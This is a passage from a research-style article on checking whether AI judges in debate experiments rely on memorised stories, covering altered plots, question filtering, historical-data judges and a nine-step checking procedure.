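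Moskvichev and Mai released the dataset with both the old and the new names so others could make that comparison. They don't claim to have solved the problem, and they suggest also paraphrasing the books, which would disguise the quotes too.

### Altered plots

An experimenter can change the plot so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the original story, Dr. Venn stays behind because the crew's breath does not fog. In an altered version, their breath fogs normally, and a blood test shows that Dr. Venn carries the fever. The question and the two options stay the same, but the right answer is now (d). A judge that remembers the original will tend to choose (a), even when the honest debater quotes the blood test.

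Suppose the judge remembers the original answer to a fraction *m* of the questions and always follows its memory. On the rest it decides from the debate and is right with probability *d*. Its accuracy is then

original stories: *m* + (1 − *m*)*d*

altered stories: (1 − *m*)*d*

The difference between the judge's scores on the original and altered versions is *m*. If *m* is 20% and *d* is 80%, the judge scores 84% on the originals and 64% on the altered versions. This assumes that the altered version is as easy to argue about as the original. The difference also includes any tendency of the judge to prefer the original answer because it sounds more plausible. Having human judges read the same debates would help show how large that tendency is.

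Testing every question in both versions has another advantage. A judge that sees only the question and the options cannot tell which version is in use. If it picks (a) with probability *p*, it scores *p* on the original and 1 − *p* on the altered version, which average to exactly 50%. For example, a judge that ignored the debate and relied on perfect memory would score 100% on the original and 0% on the altered version. The average is the same if the judge picked (a) because it was longer or sounded plausible. Reporting the average over both versions therefore removes the benefit of all four routes.

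Nobody seems to have run debates this way, probably because it takes a lot of work to alter a story consistently. In the Dr. Venn story, experimenters would have to cut any later scene that reveals the crew as inhuman. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) tested language models on a small version of this task, giving them a short story with one changed sentence and asking them to rewrite the ending with as few edits as possible. GPT and GPT-2 generally struggled to keep the ending consistent. Current models would do far better, but people would still have to read both versions and confirm that each supports only its own answer. The debaters may also remember the original, so experimenters should check that they argue from the text they are given.

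### Dropping questions that a model can already answer

Researchers can also leave the story unchanged and remove the questions that a model answers without it. *SagaScale* generated 11,584 questions about 103 novels and dropped any that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the book. This filter and checks for accuracy and popularity left 1,124 questions.

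The other steps instead favored questions whose answers a model could have learned from the web. Each novel needed an informative page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. A model with web search had to confirm each answer online, and questions with few search results were more likely to be discarded. The remaining questions have answers that were on the web but that four particular models did not know, so a later model may well know them.

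*SagaScale* asks for written answers, so lucky guesses are rare. When questions have only two options, filtering discards many more usable questions. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 100 out of 1,000 questions and guesses blindly on the other 900, getting about 450 of them right. Dropping every question it answers correctly would remove about 550 questions, only 100 of which it remembered. If four models remembered the same 100 answers and guessed independently on the rest, dropping every question that any of them answered correctly would leave only about 56.

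Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, reduces the loss. The table compares three rules for the same 1,000 questions. The middle column assumes the model always recalls the 100 answers, and the next column assumes it gives each of them correctly on only 80% of attempts.

| Rule for dropping a question | Leaks removed, perfect recall | Leaks removed, 80% recall | Good questions lost |
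|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 100 | 80 | 450 |
| Right on all six attempts | 100 | 26 | 14 |
| Right on at least five of six | 100 | 66 | 98 |

The strictest rule keeps the most questions but misses most of those whose answers the model remembers less reliably. The calculation also assumes that the model's guesses are independent. Shuffling the options stops a habit of picking the first one from producing the same answer every time, but a model may still keep choosing the same answer for some arbitrary reason, and repeating the question can't detect this.

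Also dropping the questions that the model consistently gets wrong would keep the set from having too many questions where the plausible answer is wrong.

### Judges that cannot have read the story

Whether a text is new depends on the judge. A story from 2024 will always be new to the original Llama 3.1, because the downloaded model does not change. Researchers can therefore keep using the same stories if they keep an old model as the judge. Each new generation of debaters will be stronger relative to that judge, but debate is meant to work with a judge weaker than the debaters.

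Researchers could keep the QuALITY stories if they used a judge trained only on much older text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Most of QuALITY's science fiction dates from the 1950s to the 1970s, so it should not be in talkie's training data. That data would also contain fewer of the genre's conventions, which might make talkie's guesses worse.

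The separation is imperfect. Some documents in such collections carry the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions. Talkie picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. A magazine story could have slipped in the same way, although one obscure story is much less likely to get through than facts that thousands of documents mention.

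Talkie also does worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on modern web text, even after Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), nobody has yet fully evaluated any of these historical models.

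A judge can be too weak for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues had models judge solutions to programming and logic problems and hid nothing from them. Adding a critic raised three judges' scores by 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. It made almost no difference to the other two, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancies, but in only 31% of those in debates. If talkie gained nothing from a debate about a QuALITY story, that might be because it couldn't follow the argument.

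Human judges don't have that problem, but they use up stories quickly. They may be most useful for answering a sample of the questions, to compare with the model judge's answers.

### A checking procedure (author's synthesis)

No published protocol combines these checks. The following order is the author's own synthesis of the methods above and the probes for memorized text.

1. **Compare dates.** Find out when the story, any summaries of it, and the questions and answers first appeared online. Compare those dates with the judge's training cutoff, and give the judge no web access.
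2. **Prepare a control set.** Find stories in the same genre that are newer than the cutoff, and have the same people write questions about both sets. With 200 two-option questions in each, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so smaller sets will miss moderate leaks.
3. **Test the options alone.** If the judge beats chance without even seeing the question, look for giveaways in the wording and rewrite the options.
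4. **Run the no-text baseline.** Ask each question several times in both orders, first without the title and author and then with them. A score above chance on the new stories points to wording or plausibility. A higher score on the old stories points to memory. Give some of the questions to people as well.
5. **Probe for the text, but don't rely on the result.** In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model without the books answered 44.1% of literary questions correctly, yet none of its answers quoted the source entirely word for word.
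6. **Add irrelevant quotes.** Repeat the baseline with a few verified quotes that have no bearing on the question. If the score rises more on the old stories than on the new ones, the quotes are probably reminding the judge of the plot.
7. **Filter with other models.** Drop questions that they consistently get right or consistently get wrong, then run the judge's baseline again on what remains.
8. **Alter a sample of the plots.** Run debates on both versions with the same question and options. A large gap in accuracy means that the judge is relying on something other than the debate.
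9. **Publish the no-text result for each question alongside the debate result.** Keep the answers private if possible, and repeat the checks for every new judge, because a later model may have trained on the stories, the questions or the published debates.
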